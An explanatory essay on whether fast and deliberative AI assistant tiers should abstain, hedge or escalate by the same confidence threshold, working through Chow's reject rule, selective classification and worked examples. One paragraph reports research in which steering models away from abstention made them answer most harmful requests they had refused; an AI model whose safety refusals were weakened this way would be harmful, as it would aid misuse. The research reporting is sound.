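# Should a model's willingness to abstain depend on its compute and latency budget?

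## Model tiers, abstention and hedging

AI companies sell their assistants in tiers that differ in how much computation they spend on an answer. A fast tier uses a small model, or a model set to think little or not at all, and replies within seconds at low cost. A deliberative tier uses a larger model, or lets a model think at length first, and is slower and more expensive. Every tier gets some answers wrong, and each can decline a question or attach a warning when an answer looks unreliable. Companies therefore have to decide, openly or by default, whether fast and deliberative tiers should decline and warn by the same standard.

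A person might ask a free assistant whether two medicines are safe together. The fast model's best answer is "yes", with a 70% chance of being right. The assistant could give that answer with or without stating the 70%, ask which doses the person has in mind, decline to answer, or pass the question to a slower model that might reach 95% after half a minute. It is harder to say whether the right choice would change if a slower, paid tier had finished its reasoning and also reached 70%.

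### How companies build tiers

Tiers differ most visibly in model size. OpenAI advises developers to start with GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost and delay. Google's Gemini app has Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, but people without a subscription get only Flash-Lite, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. A larger model generally needs more computation to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

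Companies also sell different amounts of thinking by one and the same model. "Thinking" here means that the model writes out intermediate text, a reasoning trace, before its answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how long that goes on. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains how developers create the setting. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, they stated the wanted effort level in the instructions that precede each task, and during training they charged the model for every token it used. The reward probably looked something like this:

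reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens used

Here e is the effort level and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which is high for low effort and low for high effort. The model learns to keep its reasoning short when the label is low effort. Thinking Machines Lab has not published the exact formula, and OpenAI has not published how it trains its own settings. The sketch has terms for correctness and length but none for declining. If a model declines more at one effort level than at another after such training, that may be an unintended side effect.

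The effort setting affects tool use as well as thinking. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and notes that lower effort brings fewer and terser tool calls, which are requests the model sends to other programs such as a search engine. In long agent prompts at low effort, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume and latency-sensitive work, is more likely to skip a search or a check. So a fast tier can differ from a deliberative one in whether it looks anything up, even when both have search available. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude also skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, so it matters what counts as simple. A one-line question about two common medicines could easily pass for a simple one.

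Users often do not choose the tier themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, a router (a program that assigns each question to a model) picked between the quick and the reasoning versions. Some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests toward cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI added manual modes and later moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Even so, OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* noted that ChatGPT could pass a question from Instant to Thinking without always showing a trace. In late 2026, ChatGPT may still continue with another model when a user runs out of thinking allowance. GPT-6 can also begin answering while it continues to think or use tools, according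 to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), so the first lines of a reply may rest on less computation than the last.

A lower "compute budget" can therefore mean either a smaller model or less thinking by the same model. The thinking slider in ChatGPT combines the two. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Instant, Medium, High and Extra High run GPT-6 Sol at different effort levels, while the last step, Pro, switches to GPT-6 Astra. The Claude app has separate controls for the model, its effort and, on some models, thinking itself, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

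Using a smaller model probably causes different errors from running a large model at lower effort. A small model may never have learned that two medicines interact, and more thinking won't supply the missing fact unless the model searches for it. A large model at low effort may have stored the fact but fail to use it. Model size and effort also can't be ranked on a single scale. Raschka points to benchmark results in which a smaller model at higher effort sometimes matches a larger one at lower effort, though the exact curves vary between benchmarks. Evidence about effort settings therefore doesn't automatically apply to model sizes, and a policy for "the fast tier" has to specify whether that means a smaller model or lower effort.

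### Abstaining, hedging, asking and passing on

Abstention means declining to give an answer because it may be wrong. In the medicines case, the assistant replies that it cannot tell whether the combination is safe. Hedging means giving an answer and saying how uncertain it is, such as "probably yes, but I am only about 70% sure". Requesting clarification means asking the person for details they may have left out, such as a dose or a brand. Escalation means passing the question from the fast tier to a deliberative tier, a search tool or a human. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) uses "defer" for much the same thing. Telling the person to ask a pharmacist is closer to abstention than to escalation, because the assistant has not passed the question on and the person has to start again elsewhere.

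Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe even if the model is able to comply, from epistemic abstention, where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. But the two are not fully separate inside models. In three model families, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with abstaining and pushed the models away from it. Abstention fell, as expected, but the models also responded to between 72% and 100% of harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined. Editing internal activity is a much blunter intervention than ordinary training, so the result may not carry over to training. Even so, a company that tunes a fast tier to abstain less has good reason to check that the tier still refuses harmful requests.

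Researchers draw the line between hedging and abstaining in different places. Suppose an assistant replies, "I'm not entirely sure, but it looks safe." The grading instructions for *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, count such a reply as an answer because it commits to one. The instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025) list expressions of high uncertainty among the forms of abstention, so a grader could well mark a similar reply as an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention more broadly, as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. Abstention rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. The *TRAPSBench* convention is more useful for comparing tiers because a hedged "yes", unlike an abstention, gives the person an answer to act on.

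The right response to an ambiguous question can depend on which model is answering. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned both answers should ask which film the person means, but a model that has learned only one has no alternative to ask about. In the paper's tests, larger and more capable models generally produced more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set. A small model can answer an ambiguous question without hedging simply because it knows only one reading.

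A model may also recognize that a question has a second reading and still not ask which one the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models that could label a question as ambiguous when asked to do so still typically answered over 95% of the time in the ordinary setting. Clarifying questions were rare, though Claude models asked them more often than others.

### Ten questions in numbers

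Four measures of how well a model handles its own uncertainty can give different results, as an invented example shows. A fast-tier model receives ten questions. It reports 80% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It reports 40% on the other five and gets two right. The company sets an answer threshold of 75%, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least that high.

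Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Here the fast tier answers five of ten questions and gets four right, so its coverage is 50% and its selective accuracy is 80%. If it had answered all ten, coverage would have been 100% and selective accuracy 60%. Plain accuracy can make the cautious policy look worse. The "standard accuracy" in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) counts an "uncertain" verdict as not correct, so the fast tier would score 40% if it declined five questions and 60% if it guessed at them.

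Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The fast tier is perfectly calibrated, since its 80% answers are right 80% of the time and its 40% answers 40% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, if you draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one will have the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The fast tier has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and equal in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

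The table below varies the example. The calibration gap is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions.

| Case | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration gap | AUROC | Coverage at 75% | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tier | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 and 2 | 0 points | 0.71 | 50% | 80% |
| Fast tier, flat confidence | 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 points | 0.50 | 0% | none answered |
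| Fast tier, inflated confidence | 95% on five, 80% on five | 4 and 2 | 27.5 points | 0.71 | 100% | 60% |
| Deliberative tier | 87.5% on eight, 50% on two | 7 and 1 | 0 points | 0.69 | 80% | 87.5% |

When the model reports the same confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to answer because any threshold lets through all ten or none. Grimbly gives the same warning, using a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% on every item. Inflated confidence is badly calibrated but keeps the questions in the same order, so the company can recover the original 50% coverage and 80% selective accuracy by raising the confidence threshold from 75% to 90%.

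A poor ranking is harder to repair. Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, and the AUROC of their confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep their error rate at the English level, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Lower accuracy explains part of that shortfall, but a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed far more coverage. Recalibration, which corrected the stated confidence values but kept their order, did not raise coverage.

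### The rule and the rate

In the table, the fast tier declines five questions and the deliberative tier declines two, although both follow the same rule of answering only when their chance of being right is at least 75%. The deliberative tier declines less because it is right more often, even though its AUROC is slightly lower. A single rule would ordinarily produce a higher abstention rate in a fast tier, so the higher rate is not evidence that the tiers follow different rules. Equal rates can be more suspicious, because the fast tier could match the deliberative tier's 80% coverage only by answering three of the questions on which it has a 40% chance of being right.

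A difference in stated thresholds can mislead in the same way. If a fast model reports 90% confidence when its real chance of being right is 75%, a company that sets its threshold at 90% is correcting for the model's overconfidence and still requires a 75% chance of being right.

If the person, the question, the stakes and the real chance of being right are all the same, should the response depend on which tier produced the answer? In the medicines case, both tiers have a 70% chance of being right, and the issue is whether one should answer when the other should not. The threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a right answer and with no answer, and people disagree about whether a tier's speed and price change that comparison.

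The first of three positions is that all tiers should follow one rule, and that their abstention rates should differ only as far as their chances of being right do. The second is that a fast tier should decline or pass on more questions than that rule requires, because a better answer is often available. The third is that a fast tier should answer more freely, because its users came for a quick reply and can ask again or check. Many versions of these positions exist only in the design of products and systems, and nobody has argued for them in print. An engineer who builds a router that sends hard questions to a slower model has acted on the second position, and one who ships an instant mode that can't pass questions on has leaned toward the third.

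## How theory sets the threshold for answering

In the 1950s, long before language models, C. K. Chow studied when a machine should decline to answer, as Zellinger, Liu and Thomson recount in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025). His machines read printed characters from business documents, where a misread digit might corrupt a record, which was worse than having a clerk deal with a rejected one. Chow's solution was to have the machine answer only when its probability of being right was above a threshold. Later researchers mostly kept the threshold and changed what a designer has to know to set it.

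### From Chow's rule to deep networks

In the simplest version of Chow's rule, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − p is below c, or equivalently, when p is above 1 − c. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80%.

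Chow proved that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections, but the proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) stress in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, for example, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A fast tier could therefore follow the rule with fairly crude confidence estimates, provided they put questions on the correct side of that threshold. It needs finer estimates if the threshold changes from one user or product to another.

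In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) dropped the assumption of known probabilities and asked what a program can guarantee after learning from a limited number of labelled examples. They described the trade-off in terms of coverage and risk, which for right-or-wrong answers is the error rate among answered questions, or one minus selective accuracy. They mostly studied a noise-free setting, in which at least one of the classification rules the program could learn is always right, and asked whether the program could answer some questions with no errors at all.

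A program can avoid errors by declining some questions if it has a finite number of possible rules and one of them is perfect. It keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where those rules agree. The perfect rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other error-free strategy answers a larger share of questions, and that the guaranteed limit on the share declined shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many possible rules, that limit can disappear. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, they found a case in which an error-free program has to decline every question. Language models don't come with a finite list of rules known to contain a perfect one, so companies have to accept some errors among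 the answers.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that lets the user set a target error rate for the images a classifier answers. The method takes a trained image classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled images. It sorts the images by confidence and searches for the cutoff that lets the classifier answer as many as possible while a statistical bound on the error rate stays below the target. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

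The confidence score only has to rank the images, but how well it ranks them matters a great deal. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested the harder task in which only the top guess counts. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the classifier's ordinary output score and more than 20% with a score based on repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The classifier and the coverage were the same, so the difference came from how well each score separated correct answers from wrong ones. The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which will be hard to achieve in a consumer assistant.

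Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred a target error rate to Chow's costs because costs are often hard to state. Their example is the cost of a self-driving system handing control back to the driver. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) showed that the best strategy has the same form whether a designer states costs, maximizes coverage under a cap on the error rate, or minimizes errors under a minimum coverage. The model abstains when the expected loss exceeds a threshold, with a random choice for borderline cases where necessary.

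The three approaches can still treat two tiers differently. In the earlier ten-question example, the fast tier had an 80% chance of being right on five questions and 40% on the other five, while the deliberative tier had 87.5% on eight and 50% on two. Suppose the company requires both tiers to reach a selective accuracy of 80%. The fast tier has to decline its five weak questions. The deliberative tier can answer all ten, including the two on which it has a 50% chance, because it expects to get eight right. The fast tier would have to decline a question with a 50% chance, so the same accuracy target gives the two tiers different thresholds. A company that wants both tiers to treat risk the same way should therefore give them the same costs, not the same average accuracy.

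### The value of not answering

Chow's rejection cost can be split up in a way that suits an assistant better. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ, and not answering is worth v, the value of whatever happens next. The expected value of answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = (1 + λ)p − λ

and it is at least v when

p ≥ (λ + v) / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule on another scale, with c = (1 − v) / (1 + λ). Computation affects it only through p and v. Longer thinking may raise p. A slower tier that can take over may raise v, but a long wait for that tier lowers it. The money the company has already spent on the present answer makes no difference, because it is gone whether or not the user sees the answer.

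Work on language models has mostly used the case v = 0, where an abstention scores nothing. For this case, He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold λ / (1 + λ) in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They also show that a model that follows the threshold perfectly has a selective accuracy at least as high as the threshold, since every question it answers has cleared it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the penalty from the threshold. If models are instructed to answer only when they are more than t confident, the test should deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% then needs a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined mainly use right-or-wrong grading, which scores both errors and abstentions as zero. With λ = 0 and v = 0, the threshold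 is zero, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score.

Take λ = 3, so that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If abstaining ends the matter and the user is no worse off than before, v = 0 and the threshold is 0.75. Now suppose a deliberative tier takes over instead. It gets 80% of the questions right and 5% wrong, declines 15%, and the wait costs the user 0.10. Passing the question on is then worth

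v = 0.80 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.10 = 0.55

and the threshold rises to 3.55 / 4, or about 0.89. If the user has to act at once and silence costs 0.5, v is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.625.

| If the fast tier does not answer | v | Threshold | What to do with a 70% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matter ends there | 0 | 0.75 | Withhold it |
| A deliberative tier takes over | 0.55 | 0.89 | Pass the question on |
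| The user must act now without help | −0.5 | 0.625 | Give it |

The 70% answer has the same expected value in every row, 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. That is slightly worse than an outcome valued at 0, much worse than waiting for the deliberative tier, and better than a silence valued at −0.5. So people can agree on how reliable a fast tier is and how much harm its errors do, but still disagree about when it should answer, because they expect different things to happen when it doesn't.

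A good fallback moves the threshold most when the penalty for errors, λ, is small. A fallback worth v raises the threshold by v / (1 + λ) compared with having no fallback. If λ is 1, the same deliberative tier is worth 0.65 and lifts the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.83. If λ is 9, the penalty for its own errors reduces v to 0.25, and the threshold rises only from 0.90 to 0.925. (A deliberative tier that followed the rule itself would decline more often as λ rose, which would protect some of that value.) When the penalty is very large, the fast tier should decline nearly everything it isn't sure of, whether or not a better model is available.

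The penalty for an error can also depend on which answer the model gives. In the medicines case, telling someone that a dangerous combination is safe is much worse than wrongly warning them off a harmless one. Franc and colleagues' version of Chow's rule accounts for this by comparing the expected loss of a particular answer with the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 9 for a false "safe" and 1 for a false "unsafe", and v = 0, the model needs 90% confidence to say "safe" but only 50% to say "unsafe". A fast tier with one threshold for all its answers would say "safe" too often or "unsafe" too rarely.

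In the example with a fallback, the 80% has to hold for the questions that the fast tier would pass to the fallback, and those are harder than average. Small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger and colleagues set large models to abstain on the 20% or 30% of questions where their confidence was lowest, and found that the confidence of smaller models predicted those abstentions clearly better than chance. The models date from around 2024, but obscure or badly worded questions will probably be hard for newer models of every size too. Zellinger and colleagues used this overlap by giving small models a second, lower threshold, below which they decline outright instead of passing the question to the larger model.

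Suppose the deliberative tier correctly answers 80% of all questions but only 60% of those the fast tier passes to it, getting 10% wrong and declining 30%. Then v is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the fast tier's threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.89. Even this average can mislead, because it includes questions on which the fast tier had very low confidence. The threshold only affects close cases, where the fast tier's confidence is perhaps 80% or 90%, and the deliberative tier probably does better on those. A company could therefore measure v separately for each band of the fast tier's confidence.

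### One formula, different abstention rates

The next, larger example gives each tier 100 invented questions, grouped by the tier's actual chance of answering correctly. The fast tier is overconfident.

| Real chance of being right | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tier: number of questions | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Fast tier: reported confidence | 97% | 92% | 85% | 70% |
| Deliberative tier: number of questions | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

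With a threshold of 0.75 for both tiers, the fast tier declines 50 questions and the deliberative tier 20. If the fast tier can pass questions on, with v = 0.55, its threshold rises to 0.89. It then stops answering its 85% questions too, leaving 70 unanswered. The deliberative tier has no better model to turn to, so its threshold stays at 0.75 and it still declines 20. Of the 50-point gap, 30 points come from the fast tier's lower accuracy and 20 from its having a better model to turn to. Both tiers use the same formula with the same λ. The two totals alone, 70 and 20, aren't enough to separate these causes from each other or from a needlessly high threshold in the fast tier.

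These figures assume that the company knows each answer's real chance of being right. If it applied the 0.75 threshold to the fast tier's reported confidence, the tier would answer 80 questions instead of 50. Each of the 30 extra answers has a 70% chance of being right and an expected value of −0.2 points, so together they would lower the expected total from 32 points to 26. The company can avoid this loss by raising the cutoff on reported confidence to 90%, which corresponds to a real chance of 75%.

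One corrected cutoff per tier may not be enough. Fumera and colleagues showed that if a classifier overestimates its probabilities for one class and underestimates them for another, no single cutoff gives the best result, because the first class needs a higher cutoff and the second a lower one. When they tested this by classifying land cover in optical and radar images of English farmland, separate cutoffs gave higher accuracy than Chow's single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they tuned the cutoffs on the same test data used for the comparison, which favors the more flexible method. The theoretical result doesn't depend on that experiment. If a fast tier is overconfident about drug interactions but not about geography, a single correction will make it answer too many drug questions or too few geography questions.

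### Hedging

The formula treats answering as a yes-or-no decision, but a hedge can express any degree of confidence and lets people apply their own thresholds. Suppose two people ask whether two medicines are safe together. One is writing a quiz and has λ = 1, while the other is about to take the pills and has λ = 9. The assistant's answer is "yes", which has a 70% chance of being right. A bare "yes" is worth 0.4 to the quiz writer and −2.0 to the patient, while an abstention is worth 0 to both (taking v = 0). If the assistant says "yes, but only about 70% likely", the quiz writer uses the answer and gains 0.4, and the patient asks a pharmacist and loses nothing.

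The hedge is better than both alternatives here, provided that the 70% is accurate and people act on it. If the two kinds of user are equally common and more than one in five patients ignore the warning, the harm to them outweighs the quiz writers' gain, and the assistant should abstain. Whether a fast tier should hedge therefore depends heavily on how people read hedges.

Hedging lowers the confidence at which an answer is worth giving. Without it, an assistant has to pick one threshold for everybody. If it hedges well, it can answer whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold of its least demanding user, which here is 50%. It should still abstain below that point. If its best answer had only a 40% chance of being right, neither person should use it, and a hedged answer would just give them more to read.

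Vague wording loses part of this advantage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a scale of ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Likely" stood for 60% to 70%, "very good chance" for 70% to 80% and "almost certain" for 90% or more. A user with λ = 3 and nothing to fall back on needs to know whether the chance is above or below 75%, and "very good chance" could mean either. A precise number would avoid this ambiguity but can sound odd in conversation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

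The same paper notes that a model can also express uncertainty by leaving out details. It proposes that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, and calls this behavioral calibration. In the medicines case, the model might be 70% sure that the combination is safe at any normal dose but 95% sure that it is safe at the lowest dose. If the narrower answer is worth 0.6 if right and still −3 if wrong, its expected value is 0.57 − 0.15 = 0.42, compared with −0.2 for the broad answer. A fast tier that can only give the broad answer or decline could not give the narrower one.

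A developer who wants accurate hedges needs a graded penalty in training. The usual choice is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying "70%", 0.27 for saying "95%" and 0.25 for saying "50%", so the model does best by reporting its real chance. The reward of 1, 0 or −λ gives no such incentive, because it only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold.

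### Stopping in the middle of a reasoning trace

A model can also abstain before it finishes reasoning, which saves time if the attempt was going to fail. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold to this case. It assigns a reward of 1 to a right final answer, 0 to a wrong one, and a fixed reward r to stopping, where r is the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Before each new token, the model compares r with the expected reward for continuing to the end. With these payoffs, that expected reward is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the reasoning so far. The model stops as soon as this probability falls below r.

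Because a wrong answer earns 0 here instead of −λ, r corresponds to the whole expression (λ + v) / (1 + λ). The thresholds of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.625 therefore apply to r unchanged. A higher r makes the model stop more often. In the results of Davidov and colleagues, selective accuracy rises with the abstention rate, so a higher r raises it, although they write that a lower r does.

The stopping rule has several proven guarantees if the model knows its true chance of success at every token. It earns at least as much expected reward as never abstaining, and strictly more if the chance of success can ever fall below r. It also does at least as well as deciding from the question alone whether to abstain. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as a single check at a later, fixed token only if traces whose chance of success falls below r don't recover before the check.

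The rule can stop a model too early when its chance of success could still recover, because the rule doesn't account for the option of stopping later. As an invented example, suppose r is 0.75 and the model's next step is equally likely to work, leaving a 95% chance of success, or fail, leaving 40%. The present chance is 67.5%, so the rule stops the model, for a reward of 0.75. If the model tried the step and then decided, it would continue in the good case and stop in the bad one, for an average reward of (0.95 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.85.

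Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible abstention policy, but only if the underlying model is itself the best possible one, trained with no penalty for departing from its original behavior. Such a model would write the correct answer wherever one exists and would rarely need to stop, so the weaker results, which hold for any model, are more useful.

The reward in this theory includes no penalty for time or tokens. If waiting did no harm, a model that knew its chances could do no better than to finish every trace and then decide. A company has to add its own penalty for delay, which can change the decision. In the example above, trying the step was worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. With λ = 3, that equals 0.40 on the scale used earlier, because the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 4 there and 1 here. If the penalty for the extra delay is 0.10 on that earlier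 scale, the model should try the step, and if it is 0.50, the model should stop. Two tiers running the same model could rightly give up at different points on the same problem because their users differ in how long they can wait. Once a tier has an answer, its latency budget affects the decision only through v.

In practice, a model's chance of success is unknown, so Davidov and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to estimate it from the model's internal activity at each token. They had the model write complete solutions, marked each one right or wrong, and trained the probe to predict that mark from every point in the solution. The probe adds about 10,000 parameters to models with billions, so running it takes almost no extra compute. They chose the cutoff on separate problems to reach a desired abstention rate, and the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the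 target on average.

They tested two small models on mathematics. Without abstention, Phi-3 got 16% right on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5 got 43%. The table shows the results when each model abstained on 90% of the problems. The baselines decide whether to abstain either from the question alone or after the first 100 tokens.

| Model | Selective accuracy, stopping rule | Selective accuracy, best baseline | Value per 100 problems, stopping rule | Value per 100 problems, best baseline |
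|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 64% | 34% | −4.4 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 75% | 6.4 | 0 |

The last two columns apply the earlier payoffs, with λ = 3 and v = 0, to the ten problems that the model answers. Qwen2.5 only breaks even without the stopping rule but becomes useful with it. Phi-3 improves a great deal with the rule but is still too weak for the task. Its 64% accuracy is below the 75% threshold, so it would do better to abstain every time.

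The comparison somewhat favors the stopping rule, because the probe can use the whole trace while the baselines use at most its beginning. Davidov and colleagues did not include a baseline that judges the finished answer, which would be slower but have even more information. The rule still saves considerable time. On average, it cut off failing traces in their first half. It saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone at 90% abstention, and 63% to 86% as many at 10% abstention.

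Mathematics probably suits the method better than many everyday questions. A derivation can visibly go wrong partway, and a developer can check the final answers automatically to train the probe. But when a small model has never learned that two medicines interact, its reasoning may look smooth throughout. The probe ranked problems better than it estimated probabilities. Ranking is enough to reach a chosen abstention rate, but a company that sets r from the actual value of its fallback needs accurate probabilities. Davidov and colleagues see room for improvement there. They leave for later work a fallback value that changes as the model reasons, which would let a model that has nearly solved a problem continue even at moderate confidence.

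## The case for one rule across all tiers

If a parent asks an assistant how much fever medicine to give a small child, an answer that leads to an overdose does the same harm whether the company spent a fraction of a cent or a dollar on it. Supporters of a single rule therefore argue that the confidence a model needs before it answers should depend on the harm an error would do, not on the computation behind the answer.

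The threshold formula supports this view, because it has no term for computation already spent. Suppose a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (λ = 9), and the parent is no worse off if the assistant declines (v = 0). Both tiers should then answer only when they have at least a 90% chance of being right. A fast tier that moved its threshold in either direction would leave parents worse off. If it gave an answer that had an 80% chance of being right, the expected value would be 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0. If it required a 95% chance, it would withhold answers that had a 92% chance, each with an expected value of 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20.

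Abstaining is worse for people who need an answer quickly. If urgency lowers the threshold for answering, it should do so on every tier, because the tier someone uses doesn't reliably show whether they are in a hurry. A parent in a hurry may be paying for the deliberative tier, and a student with a free evening may be using the fast one.

### Honesty, fairness and predictability

A plain "yes, that dose is safe" suggests a certain level of confidence. If the deliberative tier gives that answer only above 90% confidence and the fast tier gives it above 60%, the same words mean different things, and the user can't tell which is meant. This is a strong reason for both tiers to hedge in the same way, but a weaker reason for them to abstain at the same point, since the fast tier could give an answer at 60% confidence without misleading the user if it included that figure.

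Different rules for different tiers could be unfair to people on cheaper plans. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it left out people on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If free tiers answered dose questions at a lower confidence threshold, people who can't afford a better plan would receive more of the harmful answers. If free tiers used a higher threshold, the same people would lose usable answers. A company could reply that customers of a cheap product accept lower quality, but being willing to accept fewer answers doesn't mean they accept riskier ones.

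One rule gives everyone the same protection, but the fast tier will still decline more questions. That fits poorly with *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), which calls for AI that is "fair, safe, and freely available" and names health among the areas where people should benefit. A supporter of one rule could propose spending more computation on high-stakes questions, including those from free users. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when its router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI ended this routing once it had improved GPT-5 Instant enough to handle those conversations equally well.

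Predictability matters because the computation behind an answer can change without the user noticing. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, without listing the smaller model in the menu. In January, it had shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by accident and did not restore it until February 4, more than three weeks later. If the threshold for answering had depended on thinking time, that mistake would also have changed when the model abstained for people using Extended.

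With less time to think, the model in that case may have been right less often, and under a single rule it should then have declined more. But any answer it gave would still have cleared the same threshold. Users can also ask ChatGPT which model is active, although they would have to think of asking before they relied on the answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. It should consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and be more cautious and more explicit when the consequences are serious. Wrong medication doses are among the errors it should avoid. In another example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The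 assistant should ask for the name of the medicine, and OpenAI marks both a guess that it is ibuprofen and a flat "I can't answer that" as violations.

In the October 2025 version, the section on uncertainty tells the assistant to use reasoning and tools to raise its confidence where appropriate. This treats computation as a way to improve an answer, not as a reason for a different standard. The section doesn't mention tiers, model sizes or reasoning effort. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, removing "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The announcement doesn't mention separate standards for fast and slow tiers.

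The 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking contains no numbers, so it doesn't determine a threshold. Suppose a confident answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, a hedged right answer scores 0.8, and no answer scores 0. The best policy then depends on how much of a wrong answer's harm a hedge prevents.

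| Score for a hedged wrong answer | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | above 88% | 65% to 88% | below 65% |
| −2 | above 83% | 71% to 83% | below 71% |

Both rows fit OpenAI's ranking, but when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model should give it with a hedge under the first row and abstain under the second. OpenAI could therefore use a different row for each tier without departing from its published text.

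The document also leaves room for tier-specific rules in other ways. The section on uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction, which context can override implicitly. A company might argue that choosing a fast mode is such a context. But a separate honesty rule, which only an explicit instruction can override, requires the assistant to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. OpenAI also allows itself to vary some rules by product or user age, and could presumably do the same by tier.

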